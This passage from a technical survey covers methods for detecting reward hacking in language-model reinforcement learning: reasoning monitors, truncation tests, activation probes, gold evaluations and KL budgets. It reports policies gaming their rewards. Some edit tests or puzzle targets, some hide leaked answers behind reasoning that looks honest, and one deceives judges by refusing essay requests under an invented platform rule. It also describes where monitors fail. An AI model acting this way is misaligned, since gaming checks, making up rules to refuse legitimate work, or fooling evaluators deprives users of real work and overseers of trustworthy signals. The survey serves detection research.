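This weakens the case for chain-of-thought monitors as an early alarm, because recall may be lowest when an alarm would be most useful. A monitor that catches only exploits whose reasoning contains one of these words would have a recall of 37.5 percent at checkpoint 15 and 83 percent at checkpoint 44. At checkpoint 15's exploit rate of 0.45 percent, a batch of 256 rollouts contains about one exploit, so the monitor would catch one every two or three steps. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, it would also raise about 13 false alarms per step,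 far outnumbering the real ones.

A language model monitor may do better than a word list because it can recognize a plan that uses none of the listed words. It can also read the code along with the reasoning, which should help with accidental exploits in particular. The shift from accidental to deliberate exploits might happen sooner, later or not at all in reinforcement learning, where the reward reinforces whatever reasoning came before a successful exploit.

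The level of EleutherAI's estimates was unreliable, but their trend was informative. The group tried to predict which types of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10 percent of a model's responses, using only how fast the estimates rose over the first few checkpoints. Six of the 16 cases crossed that threshold. By the second cutoff, around checkpoint 14, reasoning interpolation ranked all six above the other ten, for an AUC of 1.00. Prefixes from the Qwen donor achieved 0.82, and those from Claude achieved 0.52, about the same as guessing.

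A random ranking would be perfect only once in 8,008 tries, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But the task was easy, because only two of the ten negative cases came from the model trained on exploits, and the rest came from models trained on different data. The test mostly measured whether a model had been trained on exploits, which a developer already knows. In a real run, the developer would need to predict which exploits will become common within a single policy. The donor also needs examples to learn from, so the method can't directly cover an exploit that nobody has thought of.

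### How early the model can earn the reward

Another kind of test measures whether the model needs its reasoning to earn the reward, regardless of what the reasoning contains. An exploit usually takes less work than the real task, so a model that exploits the reward can often earn it after very little reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* cuts off the reasoning at successive points and forces the model to answer at each one. The response's score is the area under the curve of proxy reward against the percentage of reasoning kept.

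A response scores about 0.9 if it earns full reward whenever it keeps at least 10 percent of its reasoning, and about 0.1 if it needs 90 percent. The threshold for suspicion is the average score of the starting model, which the experimenters assume doesn't hack, so no one has to describe the exploit in advance.

Tests of the method used models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. In one mathematics setting, the correct answer appeared at the start of the prompt, disguised as a problem number. The trained model's reasoning looked like an honest attempt that reached the leaked answer through a correction at the end. But when its reasoning was cut off early, the model already gave that answer. In another setting, the grader accepted any negative number, so the model did the mathematics normally and put a minus sign in front of the result.

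The truncation test reached an F1 score near 1.0 on a 3-billion-parameter model with a leaked answer in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for a chain-of-thought monitor. With leaked solutions to coding problems, the test scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. The monitors were Qwen2.5 models with 72 and 32 billion parameters, far weaker than current models, so the gap would probably be smaller today. But monitors struggle with disguised answers partly because the text lacks evidence, which a stronger model can't fix.

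During training, the truncation score rose sharply once the model began to hack and stayed flat in a run without the loophole. Response length changed similarly in both runs, so it did not help detect the hacking. The score therefore detects hacking after it has started. If only 1 percent of rollouts exploited the reward, the average score would hardly change, and a developer would have to look for individual responses with unusually high scores.

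Honest responses can also score highly. A model may be able to answer an easy problem immediately and still write a page of reasoning, and reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency. One suggested check is a set of clean questions, on which the score should not rise. The test also depends on the starting model being honest, since early exploitation would set the threshold too high. Finally, the test needs some reasoning to cut, so it could not be used in one coding setting where a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped reasoning altogether.

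Testing 200 responses with ten cutoff points and five answers at each requires generating 10,000 extra answers. This takes little compute when each answer is a number but much more when it is a program. For code, the experimenters generated only one answer per cutoff and used the fraction of tests passed as the reward.

### Reading internal activations

Activation monitors use the numbers that the model computes internally for each token, rather than its written reasoning. The probe in the coding example and the shortcut direction that Wu and Tang found both work this way. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built an activation monitor from sparse-autoencoder features in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*.

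They fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on ordinary instructions and one on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of examples in which a response games its evaluation. For each of the model's last four layers, they trained an autoencoder on activations from both versions, compressed the resulting features, and fitted a linear classifier to tell the versions apart. For token $t$ and layer $\ell$, the classifier gives the probability

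$$p_{t,\ell} = \sigma(w_\ell^\top z_{t,\ell} + b_\ell),$$

where $z_{t,\ell}$ contains the compressed features, $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The monitor averages these probabilities over all tokens and layers and flags the response if the result is at least 0.5.

Wilhelm and colleagues then tested the monitor on versions of Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B whose training data contained 5, 10, 50 or 90 percent hacking examples. All of these versions were new to the monitor. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers as the labels. These scores are less impressive if most answers are hacks, because a monitor that flags every answer scores 0.95 when 90 percent of the answers are hacks.

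In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose toward the end. A monitor that checked only the first part of each response could therefore work well for one model and poorly for another. These patterns describe timing within a single response, so an activation monitor that can flag an exploit before the model has finished writing it may still give no warning before the exploit spreads through the training run.

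*HACKTRACE* points out that the classifier's labels identify which version of the model wrote a response, not whether the response contains a hack. The classifier could therefore learn other differences between the versions, such as writing style. For its own detectors, *HACKTRACE* labels the behavior in each of 173,561 coding attempts by Qwen3-8B. Almost all of the exploits were prompted, because the model rarely took shortcuts without prompting.

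Detector performance also depended heavily on which behavior was labeled as positive. Some detectors learned from all attempted exploits, and others only from those that passed the visible tests. On problems with editable tests, the first group ranked attempts above honest work with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.998. The second group scored between 0.13 and 0.65, often worse than chance, because their training data labeled failed attempts as negative examples. A detector trained only on successful exploits would therefore be a poor choice for runs that begin with many failed attempts.

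The monitor has a clear speed advantage because it uses activations that the policy already computes. The table compares detectors by AUC within each problem, added time per response, and the extra tokens a language model must process.

| Detector | AUC | Added time | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B prompted to read the text | 0.785 | 35.7 ms | 1,140 |
| Simple features of the final code and tests | 0.985 | 1.2 ms | 0 |
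| Activations only | 0.987 | 3.2 ms | 0 |
| Activations and code features combined | 0.997 | 8.4 ms | 0 |

In a training run with steps of about 107 seconds, the activation monitor added 0.1 seconds per step, so a developer can check every rollout instead of a sample. This matters most while an exploit is rare. But simple code features did almost as well as activations overall, so activations add little when an exploit leaves obvious traces in the code. The text monitor in this comparison is a small model, and a stronger one would use more compute and probably score higher.

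The activation monitor also kept working when its score was used as a penalty during training. With a strong penalty, exploits made up 1 to 5 percent of passing solutions, compared with 82 to 91 percent without one. With the weakest penalty, the share was still 81 percent, because an exploit that the monitor detected could still receive more reward than an honest attempt that failed. These runs lasted 120 steps, and some continued to 360, so they provide little evidence about much longer training.

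Exploits unlike those in the training data remain difficult to detect. When the experimenters left all examples of test tampering out of the training data, the detectors' AUC for that behavior was only 0.76 to 0.82. In a separate coding environment, the version that had done best on the original data fell to 0.63, while a version that had done slightly worse scored 0.92. A developer who chooses an activation monitor by its accuracy on known exploits may therefore pick the wrong one for new exploits.

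## Held-out gold evaluations and the gap between proxy and gold reward

Monitors look for signs of an exploit. A held-out gold evaluation checks whether the policy's work is getting better. At regular intervals, the developer has the policy answer a fixed set of prompts and grades the answers with a measure that plays no part in training. Nobody has to know what the exploit looks like, so this method can catch drift that has no single cause. If the training judge grades the same answers too, the proxy–gold gap at step $t$ is

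$$g_t = \bar{P}_t - \bar{G}_t,$$

where $\bar{P}_t$ is the mean proxy reward and $\bar{G}_t$ is the mean gold reward.

### One scale for both scores

Subtracting the gold score from the proxy score makes sense only if both use the same units. Two judges that apply the same rubric already share a scale from 0 to 1, but scores from learned reward models have no natural unit. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, therefore converted every score to a z-score by subtracting the average score of the starting models' answers and dividing by the standard deviation. A gap of 0.5 then means that, relative to the start of training, the policy's answers score half a standard deviation higher on the proxy than on the gold measure.

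Without such a conversion, only the direction in which each score moves is informative. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits a separate rating scale for each judge. In one of its runs, the training judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. Because the scales are separate, subtracting 502 from 1,972 would be meaningless, but the ratings clearly moved in opposite directions.

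Even on a shared scale, the size of the gap is hard to interpret, because a lenient training judge or a strict gold judge produces a gap before training starts. Wang, Du and colleagues found that reward models scored answers from policies that shared their pretraining about 0.1 standard deviations too high. These policies therefore started with inflated scores, but they did not gain unearned reward any faster during training.

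The trend is more informative, and a little algebra explains why. Suppose a judge wrongly credits a fraction $f$ of the rubric criteria that an answer fails and wrongly rejects a fraction $m$ of those it meets. If the answers really meet a share $G$ of the criteria, the judge reports $P = (1-m)G + f(1-G)$, and the gap is

$$P - G = f - (f+m)\,G.$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $m = 0.1$, the gap shrinks from 0.14 to 0.08 as $G$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4. So if the judge's error rates stay constant, the gap narrows as the policy improves. If the proxy score rises and the gap widens, the judge's errors must be changing in the policy's favor.

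In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw proxy and gold scores diverge when they trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini (proxy) and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (gold), graded the policy's answers to held-out prompts from HealthBench-Hard. Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then fell to about 28 percent by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points over the run, a much larger change than the fall in the gold score. Ordinary overfitting to the training prompts is an unlikely explanation, because the proxy score rose on the same held-out prompts.

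A fixed bias in either judge can't make the curves diverge this way, which is why Yang and colleagues never interpret the size of the gap. They acknowledge that a gold judge whose errors change with the policy could cause this divergence.

Wang, Du and colleagues also use a measure that leaves out the starting level. Their capture index is the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward doesn't back:

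$$\text{CI} = 1 - \frac{\Delta G}{\Delta P}.$$

The index is the fraction of the proxy score's gain that the gold score does not match, so if the proxy score has risen by 1.0 and the gold score by 0.6, the index is 0.4. An index above 1 means the gold score has fallen. The ratio is unstable when the proxy score has barely moved, so it is computed only after a proxy gain of at least 0.25 standard deviations. In one run, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The gold score leveled off around step 370 but did not fall significantly, so a developer waiting for a decline would have trained to the end with almost no further improvement in the gold score.

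### Where gold reward comes from

The best source of gold reward depends on the task and the budget.

| Source | Cost | Delay | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Very low | Seconds | They pass correct code that the model copied and fail honest code with a small bug |
| A stronger judge | 20 or more times a cheap judge | Minutes | It can share the training judge's biases, or the policy can deceive it |
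| A panel of three strong judges | About three times one strong judge | Minutes | Its members can make the same mistakes |
| Human experts | Minutes of paid work per answer | Days | They disagree, and they grade too few answers to reveal small changes |

Developers don't simply train on the stronger judge because it costs much more. At the prices Yang and colleagues list, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini per input token and 25 times as much per output token. If each grading takes 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, grading 256 rollouts per step for 600 steps would cost about $160 with GPT-4o-mini and $3,700 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using Sonnet only to grade 1,000 answers every 20 steps would cost about $720.

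A panel of judges guards against the quirks of any one judge, especially if its members come from different developers. The score also depends on the rule for combining their verdicts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and based the reference reward on unanimous verdicts. Changing this rule would shift the gap at every checkpoint, which is another reason to distrust the gap's absolute size.

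Human experts are the obvious choice for checking all of these, but they are slow. At five minutes per answer, grading 1,570 medical answers takes about 130 hours. Experts are more useful for checking the gold judge on a few hundred answers than for monitoring a training run.

### How many answers to grade

The figure of 1,570 comes from a standard calculation. To detect a change of $\delta$ in the average score between two checkpoints, with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, the number of independent answers needed at each checkpoint is

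$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.960 + 0.842)^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. For $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.02$, this gives about 1,570. Halving the change to be detected quadruples the number.

Using the same prompts at both checkpoints reduces the number of prompts needed, because a hard prompt tends to get a low score both times and its difficulty cancels out of the comparison. If the scores at the two checkpoints have correlation $r$ across prompts, the number needed falls from $n$ to $n(1-r)$, which is 785 prompts at a correlation of 0.5 and 314 at 0.8.

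A change in the gap can be easier to detect than a change in the gold score if both judges grade the same answers. If their scores correlate at 0.8 and each has a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only about 0.13. Detecting a 0.02 change in the gap then takes about 630 answers per checkpoint, even if the prompts differ between checkpoints.

Evaluating more answers won't reveal a failure that the prompts never bring out. Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies on general prompts that rarely asked about things that don't exist, and the average gold reward on general prompts hardly fell. But when asked separately about invented laws, novels and companies, policies trained with one reward model made up details in 97 to 100 percent of cases, compared with 83 and 95 percent for the two starting models. Policies trained with another reward model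 often stopped answering factual questions, and the Llama policies left 98 percent of them unanswered, up from 21 percent. A gold evaluation should therefore include some prompts aimed at failures the developer already suspects.

### Judge error and rubric error

A policy trained on rubric scores can exploit a judge that misapplies the rubric or a rubric that leaves something out. To separate these two problems, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria before training. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent in both domains.

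To measure judge error, they looked every 25 steps at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these, weighted by their points in the rubric, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

Here $w$ is the criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

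| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then leveled off. On the medical task, exploitation rose about as much in the policy with 32 billion parameters as in the one with 14 billion.

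The exploitation rate can give a false alarm by rising even when the policy isn't exploiting judge errors more. Because the policy writes new answers at each checkpoint, some criteria gain credit by chance, including through random judge errors. Once real improvement slows, these errors make up a larger share of the new credits. A rising rate is therefore convincing evidence of increasing exploitation only when the training reward is also still rising, as it was here.

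The kinds of error hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36 percent, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. In 35 percent, it credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29 percent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. Studying a judge's mistakes before training can therefore give a developer a good idea of what the policy will exploit.

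The evidence that quality later declined is weaker than the evidence that it stopped improving. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score fell by 0.019, from 0.379 at step 250 to 0.360 at step 450. An evaluation with 300 prompts, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5 can reliably detect only changes of about 0.03 or more. The HealthBench score, which used 1,000 prompts and a different grader, also fell slightly, from 0.293 at step 200 to 0.277 at step 450. Every HealthBench score after the peak was lower, so a real decline is likely, but each configuration was trained only once.

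Mahmoud and colleagues measured rubric error in the medical policy trained with the strong judge, which had shown little judge error. They asked strong judges to compare this policy with the starting model, both with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent when they did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall.

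A possible reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or other faults. During training, answers nearly tripled in length and the number of incorrect claims rose.

However, the instructions for the comparison without a rubric told judges to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. This probably explains some of their preference for the starting model. Even so, a developer would usually want the same in medical answers, and the loss of conciseness is too large to dismiss.

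If the gold judge uses the training rubric, the proxy and gold scores can rise together while the answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention. Developers can detect this by periodically comparing the model's answers with the starting model's, without using the rubric.

The panel's agreement with human experts also limits what it can establish. On about 3,000 expert labels in each domain, the panel members had macro F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, so the panel members were hardly better judges by this measure. The small gap in the strong-judge runs could mean that the policy did little exploiting or that the panel and the training judge missed the same faults. The weak judge scored only a few points lower, at 76.3 and 74.5, yet training against it led to far more exploitation.

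### A stopping signal without an outside judge

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal based on the policy's own probabilities. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then compute how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view. The self-internalization gap is

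$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. It is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write, unprompted, the kind of answer it would write with the rubric in front of it.

This works because answers written with the rubric in view are a good and stable target. On the medical task, the panel scored these answers 0.75 before training and between 0.79 and 0.83 afterward. Without the rubric, the policy scored 0.25 at the start and never rose above 0.38.

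Within each of the four main runs, the signal correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peak is better evidence. The signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across three model sizes, stopping at the signal's peak lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak.

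The signal requires 3,000 generated answers per checkpoint but no outside judge. It shows when the policy has stopped getting closer to the rubric, which doesn't necessarily mean the policy has started to exploit the judge. Flaws in the rubric also affect the signal. In the medical run with the strong judge, the signal kept improving until the end, although judges that did not use the rubric preferred the starting model.

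### When the policy deceives the gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a more serious problem with gold scores. They had a gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. They then trained policies against the Qwen3 judges and had the gold judge evaluate the results.

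As in the earlier experiments, policies trained with the direct judges approached the maximum training score of 9, while their gold scores peaked and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both the proxy and gold scores rose. The gold score improved slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then rose sharply. When Liu and colleagues read the answers of a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had learned to deceive the judges, although the usual reading of the proxy–gold gap would have classed these runs as healthy. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, the policy refused, citing a platform rule against writing essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and invented the text of the rule. The gold judge gave this a high score. The policy used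 the same strategy in all of the more than 100 examples the experimenters inspected.

Adding warnings to the gold judge's prompt didn't stop the deception. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which compares pairs of answers in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. On the creative-writing part, the policy scored 89.6 percent, just behind OpenAI's much stronger o3 at 92.4 percent. The same policy scored 39.1 percent on the hard prompts, where a policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge reached 86.2 percent with similar tricks.

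These results undermine the idea that a gold score is a measure of quality. Like the training judge in the medical example, with its planted bias, a gold judge reports true quality plus a bias. When the developer subtracts one score from the other, true quality cancels out, and the expected gap is

$$B_{\text{proxy}} - B_{\text{gold}}.$$

The gap between proxy and gold reward measures only how far the two judges' biases differ. An exploit that raises both scores equally does not change the gap, however bad the answers become.

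This experiment made shared biases especially likely, because the training judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that step, the policies no longer achieved high gold scores, and the usual gap between proxy and gold reward opened. The gap was therefore least useful when the training judges imitated the gold judge most closely. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but OpenAI developed both it and GPT-OSS-120B. The trick might not have worked on judges from another developer, or on current models, which are much stronger.

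A developer can still use a gold judge, but should treat its score as a second proxy that needs checking. Wang, Du and colleagues used two gold reward models built on different base models and compared them with judges from another family. These judges agreed with the gold reward on about 86 percent of pairs. When the researchers let the gold reward influence training in some runs, they switched to the outside judges as their main measure of success.

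Reading a few responses is the simplest protection. The deception in the Llama policy would have been obvious to anyone who read a single response from late in training. A sudden rise in the gold score is a good reason to read some, since it can come from a new exploit as well as a breakthrough.

### Exact gold reward in coding

Programming tasks can avoid the problem of judging the judge. In *Countdown-Code*, where a model either solves an arithmetic puzzle or tampers with its tests, the model has to combine the given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It receives the puzzle and the test program as two files and returns edited versions of both. The two rewards are

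$$R_{\text{proxy}} = 1 \text{ if the returned test program passes}$$

$$R_{\text{true}} = 1 \text{ if the expression solves the original puzzle}$$

and each is zero otherwise. The experimenters used the true reward only for evaluation. A response counts as hacking if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. As long as every real solution also passes the returned tests, the average gap is exactly the hacking rate.

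The gap between proxy and true reward captures exploits that no one listed in advance. For example, it includes both a model that learned to rewrite the test program so that it always passed and another that left the tests alone but changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Among models first fine-tuned on data with a small amount of hacking, those that went on to hack learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The true reward leveled off or dropped as hacking took hold, so a developer would have seen the damage from the true reward alone.

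In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) reused the environment to test a training method that also rewards answers for resembling human ones. Training on the flawed tests alone ended in hacking, while their method raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 percent with little hacking. With an exact gold reward, developers can compare such remedies without wondering whether the policy has fooled the evaluator.

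Most programming tasks don't offer such a clean separation. *Countdown-Code* also tested its models on ordinary coding benchmarks, showing each model up to three tests and hiding the rest. Some programs passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones because of honest mistakes, such as mishandling overlapping time intervals. Telling these from programs that had memorized the visible answers required a language model as a monitor, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial. So with hidden tests, some gap is normal from the start, and the developer again has to watch whether it grows.

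As in the LeetCode example, even an exact gold reward misses responses that solve the task but also tamper with the tests. Comparing the returned test file with the original catches them with almost no extra compute.

### How often to evaluate

Periodic evaluation suits gradual drift because there is time to measure it. In the earlier example of twenty mild features, the judge's score rises by 0.16 over 300 steps with no improvement in the advice, so the gap grows by about 0.027 every 50 steps. An evaluation large enough to detect a change of 0.02 with 80 percent power would detect a change of 0.027 about 96 percent of the time. Grading more often would add little, and the money is better spent on more prompts per evaluation.

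Catching an abrupt exploit requires frequent evaluations more than large ones. In the worked example of the growth equation, with $k = 0.1$ and evaluations every 25 steps, the exploit would appear in about 1.5 percent of rollouts at step 50, 15 percent at step 75 and 69 percent at step 100. The evaluation at step 75 would give a useful warning. But if the exploit grew three times as fast, it would go from 1 to 50 percent in about 15 steps and could take over between two evaluations. Doubling the number of prompts in each evaluation would not help. The developer would learn of the exploit only after it dominated the run and would have to return to an earlier checkpoint.

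With automatic tests, the developer can avoid this limit by running the hidden tests on every training rollout, which gives the gap between proxy and gold reward at each step. Some hidden tests have to stay out of the reward for the whole run, because the policy could learn to exploit any that are included in it.

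## Limits on divergence from the starting model (KL budgets)

Developers can compute KL divergence from the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the same responses, without the judge, hidden tests or experts that a gold evaluation needs. They often treat this distance from the starting model as a budget for optimization. Such a budget is a reasonable guard against gradual drift but gives very little protection against a rare exploit.

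### Defining and using KL divergence

For a policy $\pi$ and a starting model $\pi_0$, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt and the sum runs over all possible responses $y$. In practice, developers sample responses from the policy and average the log-ratio. If the policy gives each of its responses 148 times the probability that the starting model does, the divergence is $\log 148$, or about 5 nats.

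Training code often estimates the divergence token by token. *iGRPO* (2026) uses the estimator $\rho - \log\rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. This is never negative, and it averages to the true divergence because $\rho$ averages 1 over the policy's samples. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens, so a budget is hard to interpret unless the developer knows whether the logged figure is per token or per response.

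KL divergence most often serves as a penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* subtracts $\lambda D_{\text{KL}}$ from the reward, where the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this penalized reward has a simple form, which Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, call the tilted policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

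At the optimum under a KL budget, two responses to the same problem with equal reward keep the probability ratio they had in the starting model. If training reached this optimum, an exploit that began rarer than equally rewarded honest solutions would stay rarer. On a problem without honest solutions, however, this ratio does not limit the exploit, because there is no honest solution to compare it with.

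A developer can also stop the run when the divergence reaches a hard limit of $K$ nats, or keep adjusting $\lambda$ to hold the divergence near a target. The developer can also just log the divergence, which puts no pressure on the policy.

### Where gold reward peaks

The idea of a budget draws heavily on Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the preferences of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the gold measure. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ responses and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. Best-of-$n$ sampling produces a KL divergence from the starting model of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats.

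With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Setting each derivative to zero gives the peaks.

| Method | $d$ at the peak | KL at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $\alpha^2/4\beta^2$ | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ |
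| Reinforcement learning | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $e^{2(\alpha/\beta-1)}$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |

With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ for reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20 nats. If $\beta$ were 10 percent lower, the peak would move to 35 nats, so a small error in the fit can put the budget far from the true peak.

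The curve is flat near its peak. For any values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, stopping at half the peak's KL loses 5 percent of the best gain, continuing to twice the peak's KL loses 8 percent, and continuing to four times loses 39 percent. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty. A run that peaks at step 300 would therefore reach twice the peak's KL near step 424 and four times near step 600, which leaves time for several gold evaluations.

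Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic fit.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain, so a KL budget set for one method doesn't carry over to the other. A KL penalty didn't improve the best gold reward at a given divergence. It acted much like stopping early and widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, although they warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. A developer still has to measure gold reward to find $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a new reward model,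 so KL can help decide when to run the next evaluation but can't replace it.

### A budget that grows with the data

A reward model that has learned from more comparisons should tolerate more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much more. For $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats, they find that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

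$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The budget should therefore grow like $\log M$. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

In the theoretical model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to any one prompt. The proof that no policy can do better has two parts.

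The first half concerns the budget. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so the reward of the response it picks has normal tails. A standard inequality bounds the average of any quantity under a new distribution by the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the old distribution. Applied to the reward multiplied by a positive number $t$, it gives

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

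and the best choice of $t$ turns the right side into $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second half concerns the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, which limits the policy's gain over the average response to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

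To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and rank them by comparing every pair. The policy draws a random subset of about $e^K$ relevant responses and returns the highest-ranked one. For large budgets and datasets, this policy comes within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper limit.

With $p = 0.01$, 100,000 comparisons support a budget of about 7.6 nats and a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations. A million comparisons raise these figures to 9.9 nats and 4.5 standard deviations. The value of $p$ here is invented, and a developer has no obvious way to measure it. The law is therefore more useful for scaling up a budget that already works than for choosing an initial budget.

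The experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold reward with noiseless labels, and about 95 to 96 percent with noisy labels.

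The fit is less decisive than it looks from these percentages. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0 percent, compared with 99.2 percent for the predicted form. With noisy labels, it did slightly better than the predicted form. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, which is the more useful finding.

The experiment doesn't use human preferences or train a policy. Both of its optimization methods select or reweight responses from a fixed model, so they can't discover behavior that the model never sampled. The theory also assumes normally distributed rewards and comparisons chosen in advance. Its ideal proxy makes the best possible use of the data, and over-optimizing it is wasteful but harmless, so the theory explains why gold reward levels off but not why it falls.

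The law also doesn't give a KL budget for the two running examples, because neither a judge that reads a rubric nor a set of tests has an obvious $M$.

### Why a rare exploit hardly registers

Suppose an exploit's share rises from $q$ to $p$ and nothing else about the policy changes. The divergence is then

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

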